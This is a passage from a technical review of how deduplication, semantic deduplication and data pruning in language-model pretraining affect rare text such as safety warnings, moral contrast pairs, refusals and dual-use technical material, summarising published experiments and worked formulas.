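Texts that appear only once may become easier to memorize after deduplication, because the corpus is smaller. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens with planted passages. Models trained on the smaller corpus were better at memorizing a password that appeared once. Lee and colleagues' results are also consistent with this. A second pass over the training data raised the memorized share of output from 0.19% to 0.26% for the model trained on MinHash-deduplicated data, while the share fell from 1.93% to 1.57% for the model trained on the original data.

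These results concern recitation, and a model that cannot repeat a manual word for word may still answer questions about it. Lee and colleagues also did not separate text that is harmful to memorize, such as phone numbers, from text that a model should remember exactly.

### Which texts lose their copies

After deduplication, a text that thousands of sites published counts the same as one that a single person posted once. The number of copies can indicate what people consider standard, official or important, and the usual procedure discards this information.

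Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, split a corpus into lines and sentences and inspected samples. The most frequent text was mainly page templates, navigation menus, copyright and license statements, advertisements and automatic messages. Long repeated passages were often fixed disclaimers. Passages with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. Elazar and colleagues found a login notice with 1.8 million copies in the OSCAR corpus, and noted that many of the top duplicates were automatic replies blocking the program that collected the pages.

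Deduplication also removes legal text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists licenses that differ only in a few names as one kind of document MinHash is best at finding. *HUKUKBERT* (2026), a project on Turkish law, removed nearly two million identical or very similar appeal court documents.

These studies provide direct evidence that deduplication reduces legal notices, disclaimers and some automatic messages. It probably also reduces standard safety warnings, crisis-line notices and templated refusals, since organizations copy these in the same way, but none of the studies counted them.

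The effect of deduplication depends on whether the program compares documents or passages. Suppose a newspaper puts the same crisis-line notice under every article about suicide. Document-level MinHash keeps the notices because the articles above them differ. Passage-level removal keeps the articles but removes the notice from nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues similarly warned that removing repeated strings might delete only the credit line, so that a model learns the content without its source. A model could likewise learn a hazardous procedure without the warning that usually accompanies it. Wenzek and colleagues report that their paragraph-level deduplication removed contact information along with menus and cookie warnings. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) also discarded any document that became too short after its repeated passages were removed, which could eliminate a brief page of mostly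 standard advice.

Much-copied text can even disappear completely. Many pipelines divide the corpus into shards, because searching it all at once is too expensive, and look for repeated passages within each one. Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified version in which the program deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. If C copies fall at random into N shards, a copy survives only if the other C − 1 all land elsewhere, so the expected number of survivors is:

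C · (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

With 20 shards, a passage that starts with 20 copies ends up with about 7.5 on average. A passage that starts with 200 ends up with an average of 0.007, so it almost always disappears from the data. Wang and colleagues used this curve to design an explicit rule that keeps more copies of passages that are short or have few copies, and fewer copies of passages that are long or very common. Models trained on the resulting data had the best overall scores in their tests.

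### When copies are a sign of quality

Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all 96 of their web snapshots, which came from different dates, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result scored little better than models trained without deduplication, although the team had expected more thorough deduplication to produce better models.

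To find out why, the researchers took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that global deduplication had kept and another on the text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. A useful page often stays online for years and appears in many snapshots, so global deduplication deleted it from the 2013 snapshot as a copy of a later one, while junk that appeared only once was kept.

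Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and clearly improved the scores. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from breaking up clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) adopted the method of deduplicating each crawl separately, which removed an average of 40% of each crawl's pages.

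The comparison may overstate the benefit of deduplicating each snapshot separately, because the test models trained on only 350 billion tokens. If all the snapshots were identical, a sample that size would contain each document fewer than two times on average, while the full 20 trillion tokens would contain it about 100 times. The harm from so many repeats would hardly show up in the test.

A later project, *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), returned to global deduplication but recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates. It then repeated some of the surviving documents, a step called rehydration. The number of repeats depended on how often the quality filters rejected documents from clusters of each size. In most of the languages examined, rejection rates were highest for documents with no copies or a great many, and lowest for those from clusters of intermediate size.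 The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate received a weight of 10, sizes with above-average rejection rates received a weight of 1, and the rest fell in between. Rehydration generally improved benchmark scores across nine languages.

The FineWeb2 paper describes an earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues (2024) that gave the highest weights to the most-copied documents. The table shows how often a text would appear in the corpus under each rule.

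| Rule | Text with no copies | Text with 50 copies | Text with 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy overall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep one copy in each of 96 snapshots | 1 | 1–50 | 1–96 |
| Tang and colleagues' weights | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| FineWeb2 weights | usually 1 | up to 10 | usually 1 |

FineWeb2 would give little extra weight to a standard warning with thousands of copies, because it treats very high copy counts as a sign of boilerplate. This treatment is based on general quality filters and benchmarks, which don't measure whether a model learned the warning.

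He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, sampled documents with common wording less often instead of deleting them. To score how common each document's wording was, they trained a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it. They sorted the documents into 20 groups by score and sampled the group with the least common wording ten times as often as the group with the most common. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. Average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.8% with no further deduplication, 37.4% with MinHash and 38.6% with SoftDedup.

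MinHash did better than SoftDedup on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, two of the three tests of factual recall without a source text, so the average scores may not predict what happens to rare knowledge. Short documents had also been removed from the MinHash corpus, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deduplication.

SoftDedup reduces the weight of a much-copied warning far less than keeping only one copy would. A warning with 1,000 copies would still have at least 100 times the weight of a document that appears once. But SoftDedup's score measures how common a document's wording is rather than whether it was copied. A plainly written original page could therefore lose weight, while a technical page full of rare terms, including one with dual-use content, could gain it. He and colleagues did not test either effect.

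### How much harm repeats do

Restoring every useful copy can harm a model, because repeated text can make training less effective. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this harm in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, using models with 34 to 344 million parameters trained on educational web text. In each run with repeats, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller set of documents that each appeared R times. As R rose, the set shrank so that the total amount of repeated text stayed the same.

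The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. For the largest model, the worst value was about 155, where the run performed only as well as one with no repeats and two-thirds of the compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple statistical model. A large set that repeats a few times behaves much like ordinary data, and a model can memorize a tiny set that repeats thousands of times without much effect on anything else. A set of intermediate size has enough weight to distort what the model learns but is too big to memorize easily.

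The worst number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. Extending the trend gives about 16 at 3.4 billion parameters. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because at around 60 billion parameters the worst number would be less than one appearance.

Rehydration improved FineWeb2 even though it repeats documents up to ten times. This is probably because it repeats better documents, while Chudnovsky and colleagues chose theirs at random, so their repeats did harm without improving the quality of the data. The experiment measured only how well models predicted ordinary text. Restoring copies of crisis-line notices would involve far less than 10% of a corpus, so the loss in general performance would probably be much smaller, but nobody has measured this for safety text.

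### Deduplication and dual-use knowledge

Cybersecurity is a good test case because the same knowledge helps defenders and attackers. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to select cybersecurity text from FineWeb. The highest-scoring part had 1.21 billion tokens, but only 0.23 billion remained after deduplication across all the snapshots. The researchers then trained two copies of an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for two passes on the deduplicated text and the other on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the original 1.21 billion. The copy trained on deduplicated text did significantly better on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions.

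The main difference was probably the variety of documents. The original set had about five copies of each document on average. If every document had exactly five copies, a random fifth of the set would include about two-thirds of the distinct documents, and uneven copying would lower that share. The deduplicated set contained all of them, so the model saw at least about 1.5 times as many distinct documents for the same training compute.

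Deduplication can therefore strengthen dual-use knowledge, even when a developer adopts it to protect privacy. The size of the effect depends on the training budget. Yu and colleagues' budget was too small to cover the original set, so every repeat displaced new text. A developer with a large enough budget to train on the whole collection would include every distinct document either way, and deduplication would only change how often each one appears.

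Global deduplication would probably not change cybersecurity's share of a web corpus much. It kept about a fifth of FineWeb's tokens and 17–19% of the cybersecurity text, depending on how strictly the classifier defined the subject. At those rates, cybersecurity would lose roughly 5–16% of its share. This estimate is approximate because the FineWeb figure comes from before its final quality filters.

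Among texts on a dangerous subject, deduplication reduces the share of widely copied ones, such as a weapons manual that hundreds of sites mirror, and increases the share of obscure ones, such as a technical paper that exists in one place. If the paper contains harder-to-find details that the manual leaves out, the model may become more likely to learn them and less able to recite the manual. No experiment has tested this directly.

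## Removing documents that mean the same thing

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings to catch the paraphrases that MinHash misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The method is risky for moral and safety text because two texts with similar content can still disagree on the one point that matters.

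### SemDeDup

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala et al., 2023) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The method runs each document through a small language model (125 million parameters) and uses the model's activations at the last token as the document's embedding. The k-means algorithm then sorts the documents into k clusters (11,000 for the C4 corpus) by repeatedly assigning each document to the nearest of k centers and moving each center to the average of its documents.

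Within each cluster, the program calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program treats a pair as duplicates if their similarity is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the developer chooses. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the document farthest from the cluster's center. Comparing documents only within clusters cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of roughly k, but the program misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

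The method worked better on images than on text. Abbas and colleagues removed half of a set of 440 million captioned images, and a model trained on the rest lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. On text, models trained on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept predicted text about as well as models trained on the 96% that MinHash kept. By training for longer on heavily reduced data, the researchers could also match a model trained on the full data while using 10–15% less compute.

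Abbas and colleagues set the cutoff ε by hand to reach the dataset size they wanted, rather than by testing whether two documents meant the same thing. At small values of ε, the program mostly removed templated pages that differed in a few words, such as a place or a name. At larger values, it also removed separately written advertisements for the same brand of shoes.

Developers still use the method. NVIDIA offers it in its data curation software, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025) combined it with MinHash to remove about 80% of a collection of manufacturing documents. But Reflection AI used no embeddings in the deduplication it describes for Beam. It checked MinHash's candidate pairs by edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

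### D4

*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) follows deduplication with a step that removes typical documents. It uses SemDeDup to reduce a web corpus to 75% of its documents, clusters the remaining documents again, and deletes those closest to the new cluster centers. Without the second clustering, large groups of templated pages would tend to have cluster centers of their own.

In its best configuration, D4 kept a quarter of the documents. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on this quarter matched one trained on randomly chosen text in 20% fewer training steps, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was about 2% higher after the same amount of training. Models with 1.3 billion parameters predicted text from sources other than web crawls better after two passes over 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 than after one pass over 40 billion random tokens.

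The same models became worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Tirumala and colleagues found that the decline occurred mostly on pages that closely resembled the training data. Those pages had been the easiest to predict before D4 removed many similar documents from the training set.

D4 keeps 25% of documents overall, so a class of documents that survives completely would quadruple its share. Rare classes don't necessarily gain, because a document can belong to one and still be close to a cluster's center. Tirumala and colleagues sorted about 600 million documents into 11,000 clusters, or about 55,000 per cluster. In a cluster that large, an advice-column letter in which an unusual moral detail is decisive could look typical in every other respect, and D4 would then be likely to delete it.

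### Two cases that differ in one detail

Consider three short texts:

- A: Nina ate the soup in the office fridge. The label on it said "Help yourself."
- B: Nina ate the soup in the office fridge. The label on it said "Omar's lunch."
- C: Someone had left soup at work for anyone who wanted it, so Nina had some.

A and C describe the same harmless act, while in B Nina takes someone else's food. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first number represents the subject, the second the phrasing, and the third whether Nina had permission. The subject has the most weight because it affects most of the words:

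A = (10, 3, 1), B = (10, 3, −1), C = (10, −1, 1)

The similarity of A and B is 108/110, or 0.98. The similarity of A and C is 98/√(110 × 102), or 0.93. With a cutoff of 0.95, the program deletes either A or B, although they call for opposite judgments, and keeps C, which repeats A. SemDeDup chooses between A and B only by their distance from the cluster's center, so the choice is effectively arbitrary with respect to the moral point.

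These numbers are invented, but real embedding models make similar errors. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for a grants program. Adding "very well" to "may be available" gave a sentence with a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bears and obesity with a paraphrase and with a negated copy. Most of the embedding models tested did not score the paraphrase much higher than the negated copy, as they should have.

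Moral text adds a difficulty because opposite judgments often concern the same subject. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) examined embeddings of tweets that people had labeled with virtues and vices. Embeddings from an off-the-shelf model showed no meaningful pattern of moral similarity. A model trained on the moral labels did better but still placed fairness and cheating close together.

### How close real contrast pairs are

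Semantic deduplication could plausibly remove moral edge cases, but there appears to be no published test of this. Researchers could test it directly by embedding pairs of moral scenarios in which a small change reverses the judgment, then counting how many pairs have similarity scores above the cutoffs that developers use. ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, would be a natural choice because it includes such pairs.

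The closest evidence comes from a study of chatbot requests, *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 make five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe requests by changing a small part of the request. They then used 11 embedding models to measure how similar each unsafe request was to its closest safe version. On a scale where 0 is the average similarity of two random requests and 1 means identical, the models' averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.73.

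Converting these averages back to ordinary cosine similarity gives about 0.68 to 0.91, so a cutoff of 0.95 would keep both texts in the average pair with all 11 models. This is somewhat reassuring, but the averages don't show how many individual pairs were above the cutoff. Some of GPT-4's edits were also far from minimal. One published example turns a question about causing pain into several questions about relieving it, with most of the wording changed.

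Kim and colleagues also tested embedding models on 250 matched pairs of safe and unsafe requests from an existing benchmark. Pairs that differed in a figure of speech had an average rescaled similarity of 0.36. The average was 0.59 for pairs that differed in context, such as stealing a car in a video game or in real life, and 0.64 for pairs about historical events. The models were thus worst at separating some of the requests whose acceptability depends on context, as it does in many moral edge cases.

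All these requests were short. A single decisive phrase makes up a much smaller part of a document of several hundred words, so it would probably affect the embedding less.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied whole documents in *CuraWeb*, a project that built a web corpus of 2 trillion tokens. They used GPT-4o to judge whether pairs of highly similar documents were really duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, it judged that 37.5% were not. The same cutoff also wasn't equivalent across embedding models, so a developer can't safely copy a threshold from another project.

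Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that false matches are especially common in technical fields, where documents share many specialized terms. If so, semantic deduplication could reduce the share of dual-use technical text, whereas removing exact copies mostly reduces boilerplate. They did not report how much text each field lost.

The solution was to require more than one match before deleting a document. Each match with a similarity of at least 0.99 adds 8 points to the document's score, each match between 0.98 and 0.99 adds 7, and the total must exceed 10. This lowered the false positive rate in the top range to 28%. It would also protect an isolated contrast pair, since each text has only one close match and scores at most 8, but it would not protect a scenario that many websites retell with small variations.

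The project's definition of duplicates includes some documents that contain different facts. Li, Zhou and colleagues give the example of tax calculators for different places, which they count as semantically equivalent even though only the template is the same and the rates differ. Removing such duplicates is reasonable if the aim is to teach a model what a tax calculator looks like, but someone who wants to know the rate in one state needs the few words that differ.

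### Choosing which copy to keep

Abbas and colleagues found that the choice of which duplicate to keep barely affected ImageNet accuracy, which was between 66.7% and 66.9% whether they kept the image farthest from the center, the nearest one or a random one. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed that the choice can matter for particular groups of people even when average accuracy hardly changes.

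The FairDeDup paper trained models that match images to captions on three datasets: a web collection of about 375 million pairs, the half of it that SemDeDup kept, and a half chosen by the paper's own method, FairDeDup. Accuracy on common benchmarks fell by at most 0.8 percentage points with either method. The paper also measured the gap between groups in the rate at which the models recognized people in 52 roles, mostly occupations. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, and smaller gaps are better.

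| Groups compared | Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | Average gap | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Masculine and feminine appearance | Largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average gap | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average gap | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
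| Middle-aged and older | Average gap | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

SemDeDup consistently increased the gender gaps but had mixed effects on the other gaps. In a separate test on labeled photographs, it reduced the share of people outside the majority gender category from 32.9% to 31.9%, although nothing in the method refers to gender.

FairDeDup finds duplicates the same way but changes which one it keeps. Slyman and colleagues wrote descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. In each cluster, the program tracks which description the images kept so far resemble least. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches that description. This undid part of the harm and sometimes produced smaller gaps than the full data did, but it widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people.

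A developer could try the same approach on moral text by keeping the texts whose judgment is underrepresented. But FairDeDup works only if the embeddings reflect the attribute it is meant to balance, and they often don't reflect a negation or a missing permission. It also keeps only one item from each group, while a contrast pair is most useful if the model trains on both texts. To protect such pairs, a developer would need a separate check for differences that change the judgment before deleting anything.

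### Why redundancy costs larger models more

Developers of large models have a growing reason to remove semantic duplicates. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered copies, some translated into Chinese, French or German and others with odd capitalization, swapped characters or missing words. For each of several models, they measured how similar a page's gradient (the adjustment that training on the page would make to the model's weights) was to that of its altered copy.

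In weaker models, the gradients mainly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. The gradients from a page and its translation were sometimes no more alike than those from two unrelated pages. The gradients from a page and a copy with the same meaning became more similar as models grew larger or trained for longer. Training a capable model on a translation is therefore closer to repeating the original.

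Large corpora also contain more near-duplicates than extrapolation from small samples would predict. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents from a corpus that had already undergone ordinary deduplication. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured the average distance from each document to its nearest neighbor. This distance shrank as a power law of sample size up to about 10 million documents, then much faster in larger samples. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster decline began at a sample size about ten times smaller.

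The researchers combined both findings in a formula. Suppose a model trains on n documents that express K equally common meanings. Let ρ be the average similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, and assume that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients. Any two documents share a meaning with probability 1/K, so each has about (n − 1)/K others that partly repeat it. The number of independent documents that would provide the same amount of training signal is:

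n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, a weak model with ρ = 0.01 gets the equivalent of about 9.1 million independent documents, while a stronger model with ρ = 0.5 gets only about 1.7 million. As the number of documents n grows, n_eff approaches K/ρ, so more documents with the same meanings eventually add almost nothing.

To measure how much semantic duplicates hurt training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. They used exact repeats, which they describe as a worst case, because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates. The smaller models did about as well as expected even with small pools, but the larger models' losses grew rapidly. The experiment supports the claim that repetition hurts larger models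 more, but it doesn't show how much paraphrases or translations hurt them. The savings from D4 also grew with model size, which is consistent with that claim.

The formula doesn't account for contrast pairs, because it treats two documents as either sharing a meaning or unrelated. A and B in the soup example share almost everything except the fact that decides the case. The gradient experiment doesn't distinguish contrast pairs from texts with the same meaning either. One alteration deleted each word with 5% probability, which would sometimes remove a "not", and the researchers still counted the result as having the same meaning. Similar gradients therefore don't prove that a model would learn nothing from the second text.

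A fixed similarity cutoff also removes a larger share of documents as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues found that the fraction of documents with a neighbor above any given similarity rises quickly with corpus size. A cutoff that deletes few contrast pairs in a small test could therefore delete many more at full scale.

Better embeddings may help. In one family of embedding models that Kim and colleagues tested, the rescaled similarity between unsafe requests and their safe versions fell from 0.68 to 0.60 as the models grew from 110 million to 4.9 billion parameters. But embedding billions of documents takes a lot of compute, so developers use small models. SemDeDup used one with 125 million parameters, and CuraWeb used one with 300 million. The small model's embeddings therefore determine whether a much larger language model trains on both A and B, even if the larger model might be able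 to learn from the difference between them.

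## Keeping the examples a model finds hard or surprising

D4's second step deletes documents for being typical, even if they have no near-duplicates. This is a form of data pruning, in which a developer scores every training example for how useful or informative it is and drops those at one or both ends of the scale. Researchers developed several of these scores on labeled photographs and later applied them to text.

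### How the scores work

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If L is the average loss per token of a reference model on that text, the score is:

PPL = exp(L)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

EL2N measures the distance between a prediction and the correct label. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, defined it for image classifiers and averaged it over ten networks early in training:

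EL2N = E[‖p − y‖₂]

Here p lists the probabilities that a network gives to the possible classes, and y has a 1 for the labeled class and a 0 for every other. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". If the label is "cat", the score is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.37. If someone mislabeled the photograph "fox", the score is 1.16. Paul and colleagues could discard the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, without losing accuracy.

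A forgetting count is the number of times a network classifies an example correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it appears. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* that networks never forgot 31% of CIFAR-10 images once they had learned them, compared with 92% of images in a simpler set of handwritten digits. Counting requires many passes through the data, so the score is hard to use in pretraining, where a model may see most documents only once or twice.

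The distance to a cluster center needs no labels. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, grouped image embeddings with k-means and scored each image by how far its embedding e(x) was from the nearest center c:

distance = minⱼ ‖e(x) − cⱼ‖

They could remove the 20% of ImageNet closest to the centers with almost no loss of accuracy. D4 applies the same idea to text.

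### What a high score can mean

When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, networks forgot the mislabeled images most often. In the original data, the most forgotten images tended to have uncommon features, such as a truck against a brown background. Images that a network never learned also ranked as most forgotten. An image can therefore have a high forgetting count because it is rare and useful, because it is mislabeled, or because the network can't learn it.

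Paul and colleagues found that dropping a small group of the highest-scoring images improved accuracy, especially when some labels were wrong. When they pruned much more heavily and kept only the hardest images, accuracy fell sharply. They suspect that the few images left miss whole subpopulations that appear in the test.

In language modeling, the next token is the label, so a garbled page is the closest equivalent to a mislabeled photograph. A page can have high perplexity because of scanning errors, but also because it contains a table of part numbers or technical writing full of rare terms. This is the problem in Feldman's theory, where a learner can't tell a useful rare example from a useless one after seeing it once.

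A valuable document can also get an unremarkable perplexity score, because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose a moral dilemma is 500 tokens long, and 10 of those tokens contain the detail that decides it. If the loss is 3.0 on each ordinary token and 8.0 on each decisive one, the average is 3.1, so the detail raises the document's perplexity only from about 20 to 22.

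### Hard examples when data are plentiful, easy ones when they are scarce

Sorscher and colleagues worked out mathematically which end of the scale to keep in a simple case. Each example is a random point x in N dimensions. A "teacher" draws a flat boundary through the space and labels each point y = +1 or −1 according to its side. A "student" has to find the boundary from P labeled points. Before pruning, a briefly trained probe with weights J scores each point by its margin:

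m = J · (y x)

Points with a large margin are easy because they lie far from the probe's boundary on the correct side, while points with a small margin are hard. Which points are best to keep depends on P/N, the number of examples per dimension. When P/N is small, easy points help the student find the boundary's rough direction, and training only on hard points leads to overfitting. When P/N is large, the student can learn the rough direction without difficulty, and the hard points near the boundary supply the missing detail.

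If the student trains on randomly chosen points, its error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If the developer keeps the hardest points and discards a larger fraction as the collection grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of points kept. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch from easy to hard examples.

These gains depend on an accurate scorer. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a very large collection brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees off, the limit rises to 46%.

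Later work strengthens the case for keeping hard examples, but under narrower conditions. In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) studied a linear model trained with squared error. With perfect labels, a perfect scorer and plentiful data, keeping only the 2N hardest examples worked best, where N is the number of dimensions. In a simulation with 40 dimensions, that meant keeping 80 examples, regardless of how many were available. When data are scarce, keeping easy examples helps only if the scorer agrees closely with the labels. Otherwise, it is better to keep everything.

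Poor labels can reverse the rule even when data are plentiful. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) showed that keeping easy examples is best in that case, provided the scorer is good. They also had a network label ImageNet photographs and select some of them for further training. Selecting easy photographs worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, and selecting hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

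These theories leave out the labeled examples needed to train the scorer. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) makes the scorer and the final model share a limited number of labeled examples. In its small-data case, keeping easy examples now did worse than keeping hard ones, because easy examples can push the final model towards the scorer's mistakes. In another case, a mixture of the hardest and easiest examples did better than either alone.

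For rare behaviors, it is hard to decide whether data is plentiful, because a web corpus can contain millions of news articles but only a few hundred discussions of a particular moral dilemma. The linear theories don't cover this situation because they have a single boundary and no rare subgroups.

Results on competition mathematics suggest that the best amount of training data to keep can depend on question difficulty, even within one subject. Dohmatob and colleagues compared published fine-tuning results on AIME, an American contest. A model trained on 1,000 selected examples solved 56.7% of the problems, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 solved 53.3%. In another study, scores on only the hardest questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. The studies used different data and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but a developer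 who looked only at the average score might choose a dataset too small for the hardest questions.

### What worked for language models

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested pruning on 7.6 billion tokens of web text. They scored the text by perplexity, by EL2N averaged over tokens, and by memorization, which is the fraction of 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly when given the preceding 32. For each score, they trained new 124-million-parameter models on only the text from the lowest, middle or highest part of the range.

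The best rule was to keep examples in the middle of the perplexity range, as scored by a 52-billion-parameter model. Keeping the middle 50% lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with using all the data, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. The best choices under the other two scores, the middle of the EL2N range and the least memorized text, did not beat the full dataset. When the trained model had 1.5 billion parameters, the gain from perplexity pruning reached 1.5%, though random pruning also sometimes beat the full dataset.

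These results partly agree with Sorscher and colleagues' theory, because keeping the easiest text worked worst. However, keeping the hardest text did not work best, probably because the highest-perplexity text contains a lot of noise.

The experiments don't show what happened to rare safety-relevant behaviors. The same filters had already removed toxic and explicit text from both the data that Marion and colleagues scored and the held-out text. The only other tests were six language classification tasks. Neither Marion and colleagues nor the image studies measured refusals, toxicity or dual-use knowledge after pruning. Average perplexity could easily improve by 1% even if an entire rare class were lost.

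Some newer methods combine difficulty with other criteria. In *Aligning the Query Space*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate instruction examples for coherence, accuracy, helpfulness and difficulty. Their program repeatedly picks the example with the highest total and lowers the scores of similar examples. Models trained on 1–2% of a 52,000-example set beat models trained on the full set in seven of nine comparisons. A rare example with high ratings has a good chance of being picked, because few others resemble it and its score is therefore seldom lowered. A refusal, however, might get a low rating for helpfulness.

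### One document under opposite rules

Selecting "informative" examples can raise or lower the share of rare documents, depending on the selection rule. Suppose every document in a rare class is among the 20% of the corpus with the highest perplexity. If a developer keeps the half of the corpus with the highest perplexity, the whole class survives and its share doubles (r = 1, R = 0.5). If the developer keeps the middle half, the class disappears. Developers have used both kinds of rule. Marion and colleagues note that some earlier projects discarded high-perplexity text as unnatural.

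The table shows how three imaginary documents would fare under rules that each keep half of a corpus. The moral dilemma is a plainly written advice-column letter with one unusual detail that changes the right answer. The technical protocol is dense with specialist terms and numbers. The refusal is short and uses stock phrases. The entries are predictions from the formulas, not experimental results.

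| What the developer keeps | Moral dilemma | Technical protocol | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | Probably kept | Probably removed | Probably kept |
| Middle perplexity | Probably kept | Probably removed | Probably removed |
| Highest perplexity | Probably removed | Probably kept | Probably removed |
| Highest EL2N | Probably removed | Probably kept | Probably removed |
| Most often forgotten | Uncertain | Probably kept | Probably removed |
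| Farthest from a cluster center | Probably removed | Kept if few documents resemble it | Probably removed |

Rules that favor hard examples tend to keep the protocol and remove the other two documents, although the protocol may be the one a developer would most like to remove. Keeping the examples with the lowest perplexity does the opposite, but it gave the worst general performance of the rules in Marion and colleagues' tests.

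The choice of reference model can change these outcomes. A model trained on scientific papers would give the protocol a lower perplexity. In Marion and colleagues' tests, a reference model trained on Wikipedia produced better pruned datasets than one trained on web pages. But Wikipedia contains few conversations, so a model trained on it might give a chatbot's refusal a higher perplexity and move the refusal into the middle of the range.

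### When a good average hides a missing class

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured how pruning affects each class of images. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the network's probability for the correct label varies most during training. Networks trained on the images it kept had arguably the best average accuracy in two of the test settings, but very poor accuracy on their worst class. When the method kept 10% of CIFAR-100, some of the 100 classes disappeared entirely. It tended to prune most heavily in classes where the original network was least accurate. A plausible reason is that when a network never learns a class, its probabilities for the correct label stay low and steady, so those images look uninformative to the method.

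Sorscher and colleagues also found that pruning ImageNet with any of the scores they tested made class imbalance worse. They partly rebalanced the classes in all their ImageNet experiments, which may explain why their preliminary check found no substantial differences in how pruning affected individual classes.

Vysogorets and colleagues explain the problem with two equally common classes of numbers. Both follow bell curves, one centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other on +1 with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns every number above it to the wider class. The error rates are:

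R₀ = Φ((−1 − t)/0.5) and R₁ = Φ(t − 1)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold with the lowest average error is about −0.17. It misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Moving the threshold to −0.33 makes both rates 9.1%. The average error rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%, while the error on the worse class falls by three percentage points.

A developer can get the second threshold without changing the training method by keeping examples from each class in proportion to its standard deviation. If each class has 200 examples and the developer wants 200 in total, they would randomly keep 67 from the narrow class and 133 from the wide one.

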